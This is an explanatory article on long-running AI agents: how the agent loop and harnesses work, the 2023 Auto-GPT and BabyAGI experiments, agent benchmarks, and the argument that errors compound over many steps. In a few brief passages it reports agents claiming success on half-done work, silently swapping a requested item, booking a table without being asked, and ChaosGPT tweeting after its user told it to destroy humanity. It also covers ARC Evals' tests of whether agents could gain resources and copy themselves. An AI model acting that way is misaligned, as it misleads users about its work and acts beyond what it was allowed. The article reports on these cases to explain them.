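# Long-Running AI Agents: Why Long Tasks Are Hard and Why Their Arrival Was Disputed in 2023

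## What a long-running AI agent is and what "long" measures

A long-running AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can take many steps towards a goal, over hours or days, without a person directing each one. It can use the tools to open files, run programs, search the web or edit code, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. The idea became widely known in 2023 through programs such as Auto-GPT, which mostly failed, and people disagreed over whether working versions were one year or decades away.

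The dispute matters because much paid work comes as projects of days or weeks, and a system that loses track of its task after ten minutes can help with such projects but cannot take them over. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-4, the leading public model in March 2023, had a 50% chance of finishing a software task that takes a skilled person about four minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its set of tasks gave unreliable figures above 16 hours.

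### The agent loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then to follow instructions and do useful work. Part of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Developers find it harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as it is in many long tasks.

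On its own, a model can only write text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software reads its output, carries out any request to use a tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. A step is one round of this loop, in which the model chooses an action and receives the result.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, walks through a small job in its documentation for developers. Someone asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) The harness sends the model this request together with some standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and the job then takes four steps:

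1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests that goes with it. The harness returns the contents of both.
3. The model asks for a change to auth.ts and for another run of the tests. This time all three pass.
4. The model writes a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug, and asks for no tool. The harness treats the absence of a request as the end of the job and hands the sentence to the user.

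The harness did not evaluate the work. GitHub's documentation for a similar coding agent describes the surrounding program as "purely mechanical". This program runs whatever tool the model selects and calls the model again, and the model's output determines when the work stops. An agent can therefore stop too early, leaving the job half done but reporting success. It can also run for a very long time, which Anthropic warns may happen with open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase". Anthropic lets developers cap the number of steps or the money spent. A cap of two steps would have ended the job in the example above before the agent changed anything.

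In most everyday use, a person checks the agent's work before making the next request. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a user who asks for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns something that seems to work. The user then checks it by hand and writes the next request. A long-running agent works for dozens, hundreds or thousands of steps without that check, so the agent or its harness has to do any checking in between.

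The model's only information about the job is the text that the harness sends it at each step. Its context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at once. *PRO-LONG* (2026) notes that current models can take in a million tokens or more, which is the length of several long novels. An agent can still fill the window, because the instructions, the tool descriptions, and every request the model has made and result it has received accumulate there. Reading one big file can add thousands of tokens in a single step. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's harness replaces the older part of the history with a summary. The summary may leave out specific instructions from early in the job, so Anthropic advises developers to keep permanent rules in a separate file, which the harness sends again with every request.

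Some harnesses do all this much better than others, which affects agents' results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and that the harness is often what limits an agent. The survey uses "agent" to mean only the model and the way it turns its output into actions, and counts the harness separately, but many other writers use the word for the whole assembly. Before METR tests a model, it tries the model on a small practice set of tasks, picks a suitable harness from several and fixes spurious failures. An agent's score therefore always depends on both the model and the harness, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

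### Human time, clock time and steps

A "long" task may be one that would take a skilled person a long time, one that keeps the agent running for a long time, or one that takes many steps. These often go together, but a task can be much longer by one measure than by another, and switching between the measures causes a lot of confusion about agents.

The best-known figures measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. These professionals start without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already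 knew it would often be faster, so a "two-hour task" may take less than two hours for the person who would normally do it.

An agent's time horizon measures the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). A time horizon of ten hours therefore does not mean that the agent can run by itself for ten hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer actions. They often produce in one go what a programmer would build up through trial and error, and they need to look up less.

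How long an agent runs is weak evidence of its ability unless one also knows what it did in that time. An agent five times as fast as a skilled person needs only eight hours for a task that would fill that person's forty-hour week. But an agent told to watch a three-day computation, checking it once an hour and restarting it after a crash, will run for three days and take perhaps a hundred steps, nearly all of them trivial. A person would spend an hour or two in total on the same job. Clock time also depends on the speed of the computers and on the set-up, which is the reason METR gives for not publishing it.

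Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of steps it takes, meaning the decisions or actions that must follow one another from start to finish. Counting steps requires no human volunteers, but a step can be almost any size. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out over 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Each step involved looking up a word's number in a list and adding it to a running total. A person with the list and a calculator, taking five seconds a word, would finish in about three hours and need no skill. GPT-5 also did the whole chain within a single answer, which would count as one step in the agent loop. The bug fix in auth.ts took four steps but was in most respects more demanding.

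Human time is probably the best of the three measures for judging whether agents can take over long work, since it reflects both how much there is to do and how hard it is. But hours should be added together only when the parts of the work depend on one another. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could split them among a thousand people or copies of a model. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

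### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

A long-horizon task is one that needs many dependent steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes it as reasoning, tool use, observation and revision, repeated over many interdependent steps and sometimes across several context windows or work sessions. People confuse the phrase with "long context" and "long-term memory", and much of the survey by Chen and colleagues depends on distinguishing the three terms.

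A long horizon is a property of the task, so it stays the same whichever system attempts it. A long context is a property of the model, which can take in a great deal of text at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system. It means that something the agent learned at one step, or in one session, is still available at a later one, whether in the context window, in a file it can search, or in the model itself after further training.

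A long horizon, a long context and long-term memory can each occur without the others. An agent can carry out a long task with a short context window if its harness keeps summarising or discarding finished work, though this risks losing something a later step will need. A model with an enormous context window has no useful long-term memory if every session starts with no record of earlier ones. A shopping assistant that stores a customer's shoe size from month to month has long-term memory, but it may never face a task of more than three steps. Summarising an eight-hundred-page report requires a long context but hardly any horizon, since a model with a large enough window can do it in one step.

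People confuse context and memory most easily, because both concern what an agent "knows" about its own work. *PRO-LONG* separates accessed information, which is in the context window now, from accessible information, which the agent can fetch from a log, a set of notes or a database. To fetch it, the agent has to take an action, and it needs some reason to look. An agent may write down on Monday that a certain repair does not work, then try the same repair on Wednesday because nothing in its window pointed to the note. A larger window would help up to a point, though performance tends to degrade as the text in the window grows.

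### Planning and execution

A model may handle each step of a job well and still, as part of an agent, fail to finish the whole job reliably. Chen and colleagues call this shortfall the "horizon gap". METR had already noticed it in March 2025, when it introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge that any single action needs. An agent can fail like this in at least two ways: it may choose the wrong steps, or it may choose the right ones and carry them out badly.

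Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which is choosing the steps and their order, from execution, which is carrying them out. In their example, an agent booking a flight might plan to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for every available flight, then apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. It executes the plan by going through the flights one by one, fetching each fact and combining it with what it has found so far. The customer may end up with the same bad ticket whether the agent left baggage out of the plan, which is a planning failure, or read the baggage allowance off the wrong line for the thirty-eighth flight, which is an execution failure.

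It is often hard to tell from outside whether the planning or the execution went wrong. Some researchers took models' failure on longer versions of simple puzzles as a sign that models cannot really reason. Sinha and colleagues replied that the models often follow the correct plan for many steps before they slip, so they evidently have the plan. They designed the running-total task to test execution by itself. The task gives the model the list of words and numbers, so it needs no outside knowledge, and supplies the word to look up at each turn, so it has nothing to plan. In one experiment with models from two open families, nearly all got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

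That result shows that a model can fail at a long task even with a perfect plan. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the task is artificial and the models in that experiment had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-5 was allowed to reason when it reached 2,100 steps. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

In real agents, planning and execution are seldom as separate as in the experiment, because the loop lets the model revise its plan after every result. Chen and colleagues describe a range of approaches. At one end, the agent writes a full plan and then follows it, which takes less computation and keeps the work coherent but fails when something happens that the plan did not foresee. At the other end, the agent plans one step, looks at the result and plans again, which handles surprises better but takes more computation. The field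 has moved towards planning step by step, perhaps further than it needs to. Chen and colleagues report a study of tasks made up of well-defined queries to data tools, which found that agents that planned everything in advance, and replanned only when something went wrong, were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action, while using only a third to a half as many tokens.

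## Auto-GPT and the other agents of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. About two weeks later, two people who were not AI researchers had each written a program that prompted it in a loop. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, presented the forerunner of BabyAGI on 28 March. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March, according to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023).

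Neither program contained a new model. Each was a harness around GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced with stronger models.

### How Auto-GPT worked

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Auto-GPT put these into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and added the same instructions every time. A developer who ran the loop by hand for a night reproduced the whole prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The developer's agent, Story-GPT, had one goal, to write a short story about flowers.

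A few constraints followed the goal. The model had to work without the user's help. It also had to save important information to files immediately, because its short-term memory held only about 4,000 words. A list of 20 commands came next and let the model search Google, search a web page for the answer to a question, read and write files, run Python code, generate an image, send a tweet, or start another copy of a model and give it a subtask. The last two commands were "do nothing" and "task complete".

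The model had to reply in a fixed format, with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, criticism of itself, a sentence for the user and one command. Auto-GPT then picked the command out of the reply and ran the matching code, as *Technical dive into AutoGPT* explains. Story-GPT's first command was a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings. The result (white roses for purity, yellow for jealousy) went into the next prompt, followed by a standard request to choose the next command. By default the program waited for the user to approve each command, but the user could approve several steps in advance or switch approval off.

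The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,000 tokens, which a long run soon outgrew. Auto-GPT kept as many recent messages in the prompt as would fit. It also saved earlier replies and results in a vector database, which stores each passage as a list of numbers so that software can find passages with a similar meaning. At each step, the program looked up saved passages that seemed relevant and put them back into the prompt. *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes a prompt made up of the standing instructions, a summary of past events and the call to choose a command.

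The database probably mattered little, despite the attention it attracted. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, pointed out that a run seldom produced more than a few thousand memories, which a computer can compare one by one in less than a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. Dan Chen of the investment firm Sequoia read the code for *Exploring Autonomous Agents* and thought that saving everything to a plain file would have worked just as well.

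Some of the faults were ordinary bugs. The forum post reports that each of the model's replies seemed to enter the prompt twice, once from the stored memory and once from the message history, which wasted limited space. When Story-GPT started a second agent to think up story ideas, that agent never received the flower meanings the first had just looked up. Later, to choose among eight ideas that already had ratings, the model wrote a Python program to find the highest rating. The developer concluded that most of the delegation was pointless, since the second agent was the same sort of model and could not decide anything the first couldn't. Removing it cut the number of calls roughly in half.

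### BabyAGI's task list

Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" to write business plans and marketing copy, and wondered whether software could run the whole process. He based the program on his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East for *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* that he starts with the first item on his to-do list, adds new ones during the day, and reorders the list at night. The version he put on GitHub had 105 lines of code.

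BabyAGI sent the first task on its list to the model, along with the overall objective and any related earlier results, and stored the answer. It then prompted the model to write new tasks based on that answer, and then to rank the whole list again, before starting over with the new top task. Execution, creation and ranking each had a separate prompt, and people usually described them as three agents, although the same model could do all three jobs.

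The original version could only write about its tasks. If the top task was to email ten customers, the model produced text about emailing customers. Other developers soon added tools that let it act. The loop also wrote new tasks after every result and had no step for deciding whether the objective had been met, so it could easily run forever.

### What happened when people ran them

Both programs spread quickly. On 13 April 2023, Xiao reported that Auto-GPT had collected 44,000 GitHub stars (roughly, public bookmarks) in seven days. New Atlas' *The insane promise* reported that it had more than 100,000 about a month after its release. By then, Dan Chen noted, it had more stars than the Python programming language. Stars measure interest, though, and many of the people who installed the program were disappointed.

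One of them, who wrote the New Atlas article, asked Auto-GPT to find songs for a singalong. The run began well. The agent picked five easy campfire songs and began putting the lyrics and chords into sheets. It replaced one song without reporting the change, and it saved three songs in one file and the other two in separate files, but the writer considered this close enough.

The agent could have issued the "task complete" command at that point, but it started over. It spent ten or more steps searching music websites for more songs without adding anything to the list. The writer stopped it after 94 requests to the model, which had cost about 45 cents. Given the same goals, ChatGPT with an add-on for web access returned a list of songs almost at once, though none of its links worked.

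This was the writer's most successful attempt. A bot for designing birthday cards worked for ten minutes and returned the text it had started with, plus three short bullet points. Another, meant to find technology stories, almost immediately got stuck repeating Google searches.

The programmer Dan Corin kept a more detailed log, and published it on 23 April as *Auto-GPT* (2023). He first asked for help with investments. The agent searched for well-performing stocks and funds, downloaded a Forbes article, then repeatedly tried to download it again, even after Corin asked for some mutual funds. On a second attempt with the same goals, it drew up a five-point plan and chose the command "do nothing". When Corin asked it to find some stocks worth buying, it produced the same plan and chose "do nothing" again.

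Corin then gave the agent a much easier task, to find one simple, healthy recipe and save it to a file. The agent found a suitable page on the Food Network's website and used a command for asking questions about a web page, entering "Find a simple and healthy recipe". The answer was that the text did not provide information on finding one. The agent tried the same site several more times before it recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that did not work. Corin could not tell whether the model had made up the address or the website had moved the page.

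In other cases, agents clearly made things up. One that Dan Chen asked to plan a daughter's birthday party began by trying to open a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. Agents also drifted off task. One that the developer Sully Omar built to research the market for waterproof shoes began looking into shoelaces. "They get confused," Omar told Fast Company Middle East, adding that agents could not recognise that they had already done something and were going in a loop.

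People also worried about cost, though the figures most often repeated were close to a worst case. Xiao assumed that every step would fill GPT-4's whole context window, with 6,400 tokens of input and 1,600 of output. At OpenAI's prices, this came to 28.8 cents a step, or $14.40 for a small job of 50 steps. The song-finder cost less than half a cent per request. The more serious problem was that an agent stuck in a loop kept spending money without making progress, and Xiao cites users whose agents had looped all night. Xiao also objected that Auto-GPT could not save a successful series of steps for reuse, so a user who had paid for one recipe had to pay for the whole search again to get another.

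Some runs went better. In The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (2023), the computer science student Clayton O'Dell describes asking Auto-GPT for a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table free the following Friday. When Google searches gave poor results, the agent rewrote its code to use another search engine and tried again. O'Dell says it then booked a table without being asked, though the article does not mention a confirmation from the restaurant. A couple of hours of testing cost less than 20 cents. These agents could sometimes get around an obstacle, but a handful of anecdotes is not enough to tell how often.

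### The first careful tests

In 2023, ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, ran one of the first systematic tests of AI agents, to find out whether an agent could acquire money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and adapt to obstacles. Such an agent might be hard to control. The researchers built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to tools, and gave them twelve tasks. One of the easier tasks was to retrieve information from the files on a computer. A much harder one was to carry out a complete phishing attack, which included researching the target and building a fake website.

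The agents finished only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. ARC Evals warned that this result gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that further training of the existing ones might produce much more competent agents. One reader objected that the study tested whether these particular agents would do a task, although the important question was whether any agent ever could, given several tries and some help. This seems a fair criticism if the aim is to rule out a danger, but the stricter test was right for judging whether agents were reliable enough to work unsupervised.

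Other researchers built larger sets of automatically scored tasks, or benchmarks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks set on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for managing code and a system for running a web store. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, work out an efficient route between them on a map, and write the route into a file on the code site. The scoring program checks whether the file ends up with the right contents, so the agent can use any sequence of steps that produces them.

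The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. Zhou and colleagues describe the tasks as "long-horizon", and they do need several dependent steps, but they take people very little time.

Some of the failures came from the instructions. The researchers had included a few impossible tasks and told the model to stop if it met one, and GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to the 14.41% above. The researchers had written the tasks as variations on templates, and GPT-4 succeeded at every variation of only four of the 61 templates they analysed. GPT-3.5 made up answers, repeated invalid actions and ran out of steps, problems that Auto-GPT's users would have recognised. Zhou and colleagues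 suspected that the models were bad at exploring and at recovering from failure.

GAIA, a benchmark from November 2023, consists of 466 questions that are simple for a person but tedious to answer. One begins with a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant must identify the smaller figure, find out which group of astronauts that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group had spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) report in *GAIA* that people got 92% of the questions right, taking from 6 minutes for the simplest to 17 for the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins got 15% right and answered none of the hardest questions correctly. Even that score was generous, because the researchers chose the plugins by hand for each question.

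Auto-GPT chose its own tools, but Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, called its results disappointing. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that on the questions whose answers the researchers kept private, Auto-GPT scored 15.05% at the easiest level, 0.63% at the middle level and 0% at the hardest. Its average was 5%, against 4% for GPT-4 without tools, so on this evidence the loop that had excited so many people added about one percentage point.

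*SWE-bench* (2023) took 2,294 real problems that users had reported in 12 Python projects and asked models to fix them by changing the code. Claude 2 did best, fixing 1.96%. The benchmark gave no human score, but human programmers had already fixed every problem, and the tests came from their fixes. The models had to write each change in a single attempt, without running the code and trying again, so their scores are little evidence of what agents could do.

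All these scores are now out of date. In *WebOperator*'s (2025) comparison, an agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reaches 53% on WebArena. It is unclear how high a perfect agent could score. *WebATLAS* (2025) takes the human score of 78% as a sign that many of the tasks cannot be done, and uses a cleaned-up set of 165 tasks. But Zhou and colleagues attribute half of the human failures to people misreading the request or giving incomplete answers, which a careful agent could avoid.

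*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, scored 64.8% on the 165 GAIA questions with public answers. Some of those answers may have leaked into its training, but much stronger models have appeared since. Models have progressed furthest on SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark's human-checked subset no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

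### Two reactions to the same demonstrations

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* (2023) that Auto-GPT had so far accomplished nothing at all, though he then acknowledged that some people had found it useful for market research. But he did not think the failures were much evidence about the future. He thought that loops were "easy enough to fix" by checking for them, and that nobody had yet tried the obvious remedies for distraction. The program was only weeks old, and better models were coming.

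Mowshowitz also argued that progress might come in jumps. An agent splits a goal into subtasks until each is small enough to do directly. Once it can reliably complete subtasks of a certain size, developers can treat these as single actions, build larger tasks out of them, and repeat the process. He expected the tinkering to reveal which problems lay in the models and which a better harness could solve. He was also glad that people were building agents while the models were weak, because otherwise capable agents would arrive suddenly later.

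Mowshowitz was partly answering Sarah Constantin, who doubted that this kind of wrapping would produce a true agent any time soon. Constantin thought that a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stayed the same as its way of understanding the world changed, and that AI was nowhere near having either. Mowshowitz granted that current Auto-GPT lacked such stable goals and that this might be a fatal weakness, but he expected a few years of work by "the whole internet" to fix it. They disagreed about whether the missing parts were a matter of engineering or something that nobody knew how to build.

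Others doubted the demonstrations themselves. A digest of links on the forum LessWrong, dated 24 April 2023, remarked: "'GPT agents' are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?" It offered no argument, but there was evidence elsewhere. New Atlas looked at a website that Auto-GPT had supposedly built by itself and found a contact form on a coloured background. Joshua Browder announced that he had given Auto-GPT access to his bank account and email and was $217.85 better off, mostly from cancelled subscriptions and a complaint about the Wi-Fi on a plane. New Atlas noted that Browder was the chief executive of DoNotPay and suspected that an app from the company had done most of the work.

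A reader who replied to the LessWrong digest took "fake" to mean that the demonstrations exaggerated the agents' chances of success. The reader's example was ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT whose user had told it to destroy humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that April, it ran some Google searches and tweeted about a Soviet nuclear bomb. It wrote as though it were carrying out a plan, but it had effectively no chance of success. The reader still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss such programs, because they were harmless only for now.

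The two reactions are compatible, since a demonstration can be misleading about the present and still point to something that will work later. *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, a programmer's blog post, set out what would count as working: someone gives an agent a high-level description of a change to some software, comes back an hour later and finds it ready for review. No agent its author knew of could do that. People who doubted that one soon would had four main reasons:

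- Small errors compound over a long series of steps.
- Agents do not notice and repair their own mistakes.
- Agents lose track of what they are doing and what they have already done.
- Long tasks may need long training, because it takes so long to find out whether an attempt has succeeded.

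## The argument that small errors compound

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If a single mistake is enough to ruin the result, an error rate that hardly matters in a short job makes failure almost certain in a long one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at New York University and Meta, gave the best-known version of this argument at NYU's debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* on 24 March 2023, six days before Auto-GPT appeared.

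### LeCun's formula and its premises

LeCun's argument was about tokens rather than agents. Today's language models are autoregressive, meaning that each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun accepted that training could reduce *e* but not that it could remove the problem, and he concluded that such models are "doomed".

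*Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a talk that LeCun gave at MIT in July 2023, records the same formula and LeCun's preferred alternative, a system that would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions and then choose the ones that best met its objective. LeCun (2025) still had the formula on a slide in September 2025, with the words "assuming independence of errors".

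The argument also applies to agents if one counts steps instead of tokens. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and fewer than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks.

This calculation has three premises:

- **Errors are independent.** A mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely.
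- **The error rate is constant.** The five-hundredth step is as likely to go right as the first.
- **Any error is fatal.** Nothing the agent does later can repair it.

According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. Fridman had asked whether a model might correct itself because its training data pulls it back towards the truth. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but considers it an empirical question whether the premises hold for trained systems, particularly those in which a checking program guides the model.

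An agent's average error rate per step is not enough to work out how often it will finish a long task, because the result also depends a good deal on whether the errors are independent. Suppose an agent does tasks of 100 steps and gets 1% of steps wrong on average. If the errors are independent, it completes 37% of the tasks without a mistake. If they all fall in one task out of ten, where it gets a tenth of the steps wrong, the average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 90% of the tasks without a mistake.

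### How far a given accuracy reaches

If all three premises hold, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of *n* steps when *p*^*n* = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(0.5), so *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). Sinha and colleagues give the general version, in which an agent can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with probability *s*.

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
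|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is very nearly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. A LessWrong commenter who agreed with LeCun, quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, described halving the error rate as "a truly outstanding feat" that would only double the length of a model's coherent output. Sinha and colleagues stress how much a small gain in accuracy can lengthen the tasks a model can complete. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps gains less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation on a test of short questions, but its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

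Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a single step right. To double the length of task it can complete at that same 50% success rate, its accuracy per step has to rise to 71%. The next two doublings require 84% and 92%. The tenth requires 99.93%, only 0.07 percentage points more than the ninth. Task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

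The formula does not determine how error rates will change, so it favours neither reading. LeCun's conclusion requires them to stop falling or to fall too slowly to matter, and the optimists' requires them to keep halving at a reasonable pace. The formula does show why a model that always makes some errors can still be useful, since a 50% horizon of a million steps requires an error rate of about one in 1.4 million.

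### Models that make more mistakes after making mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the second premise with their running-total task, in which the model looked up numbers from −99 to 99 in a list of 100 common five-letter words and added them to the total. They scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This kept one early slip from making every later turn count as an error, so they could see whether the error rate itself changed.

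The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. Qwen3-32B's trouble getting through 15 turns was already a sign of this, since a model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have had an even chance of reaching turn 69.

The models stayed close to perfect over many turns when the researchers asked only for the number that went with a word, or only for the sum of two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a supplied number to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. Measuring a model's accuracy on the parts of a job may therefore overstate its accuracy on the whole job, because keeping track of the current state is itself a source of error.

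The rising error rate had two likely explanations. The growing length of the text alone might have made the models less accurate, or they might have been responding to their own earlier errors, which stayed in the context window. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

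Both explanations were partly right. Even with a history free of errors, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more errors the researchers planted in the history, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context window contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

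Larger models largely overcame the first problem but not the second. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose.

Self-conditioning means that a model's errors are not independent, but it cannot explain why models so seldom complete a long run without a mistake. It starts only after the first error, and if any error is fatal, the task has already failed by then. The chance of a flawless run therefore depends only on how accurate the model is before it makes a mistake. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which an agent could still recover from a mistake, because it makes the agent less reliable when it needs to fix one.

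Self-conditioning may be common in such tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. One shopping agent got stuck in an endless loop, rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, much as Auto-GPT had done. These percentages depend on subjective judgements about what counts as a repeated mistake, so they are much weaker evidence than the results with planted errors.

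### What reasoning before answering changes

In the experiments above, the models had to give each total immediately. Sinha and colleagues then tested versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Self-conditioning disappeared in these models, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

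The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right result, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The set-up also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn afresh, and its written reasoning did not refer back to its old answers. The experiment does not show which is correct. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step was not enough, since the Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they did so.

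Other remedies had mixed results. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 at first, but it used up the context window sooner and made accuracy collapse more sharply later. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context window worked well, though few real tasks can be continued from the last answer alone. Taking a majority vote among several answers to each turn helped only slightly.

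Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do within one answer. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, could add up over 100. For each leading model, the researchers searched for the longest list that it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the constant success rate per step that would produce this result.

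| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although the implied success rates differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The optimists' arithmetic predicts this effect. GPT-5's result also weighs against the view that autoregressive models soon drift into error, since the model wrote thousands of tokens to produce it. However, the researchers tested each leading model on only 20 to 50 lists. Addition is also unusually easy to chain, because a network could in principle add many numbers at once. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, which are probably harder to shortcut, and found the same pattern. Without reasoning, the models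 could not multiply even two matrices, but with it they could multiply many more.

### An older result from imitation learning

Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs by imitation had studied a similar problem long before. A program that learns only from recordings of an expert has examples only of the situations the expert got into. Its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake.

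Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the task's length. A task of *T* steps has *T* chances for a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. Suppose a program goes wrong on 1% of steps while on the expert's path and gets every step wrong after leaving it. It will average about 0.5 mistakes in a 10-step task and about 2 in a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

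The commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun* applied this reasoning to language models, using chess as an example. A model analysing a game may wrongly write that a player has captured the queen. Chess books do not contain this kind of mistake, so the model has never learned how to continue from it. It treats the capture as real, and its later moves make less and less sense. The commenter thought fixing this would take a collection of models' mistakes, with corrections, many times larger than the internet.

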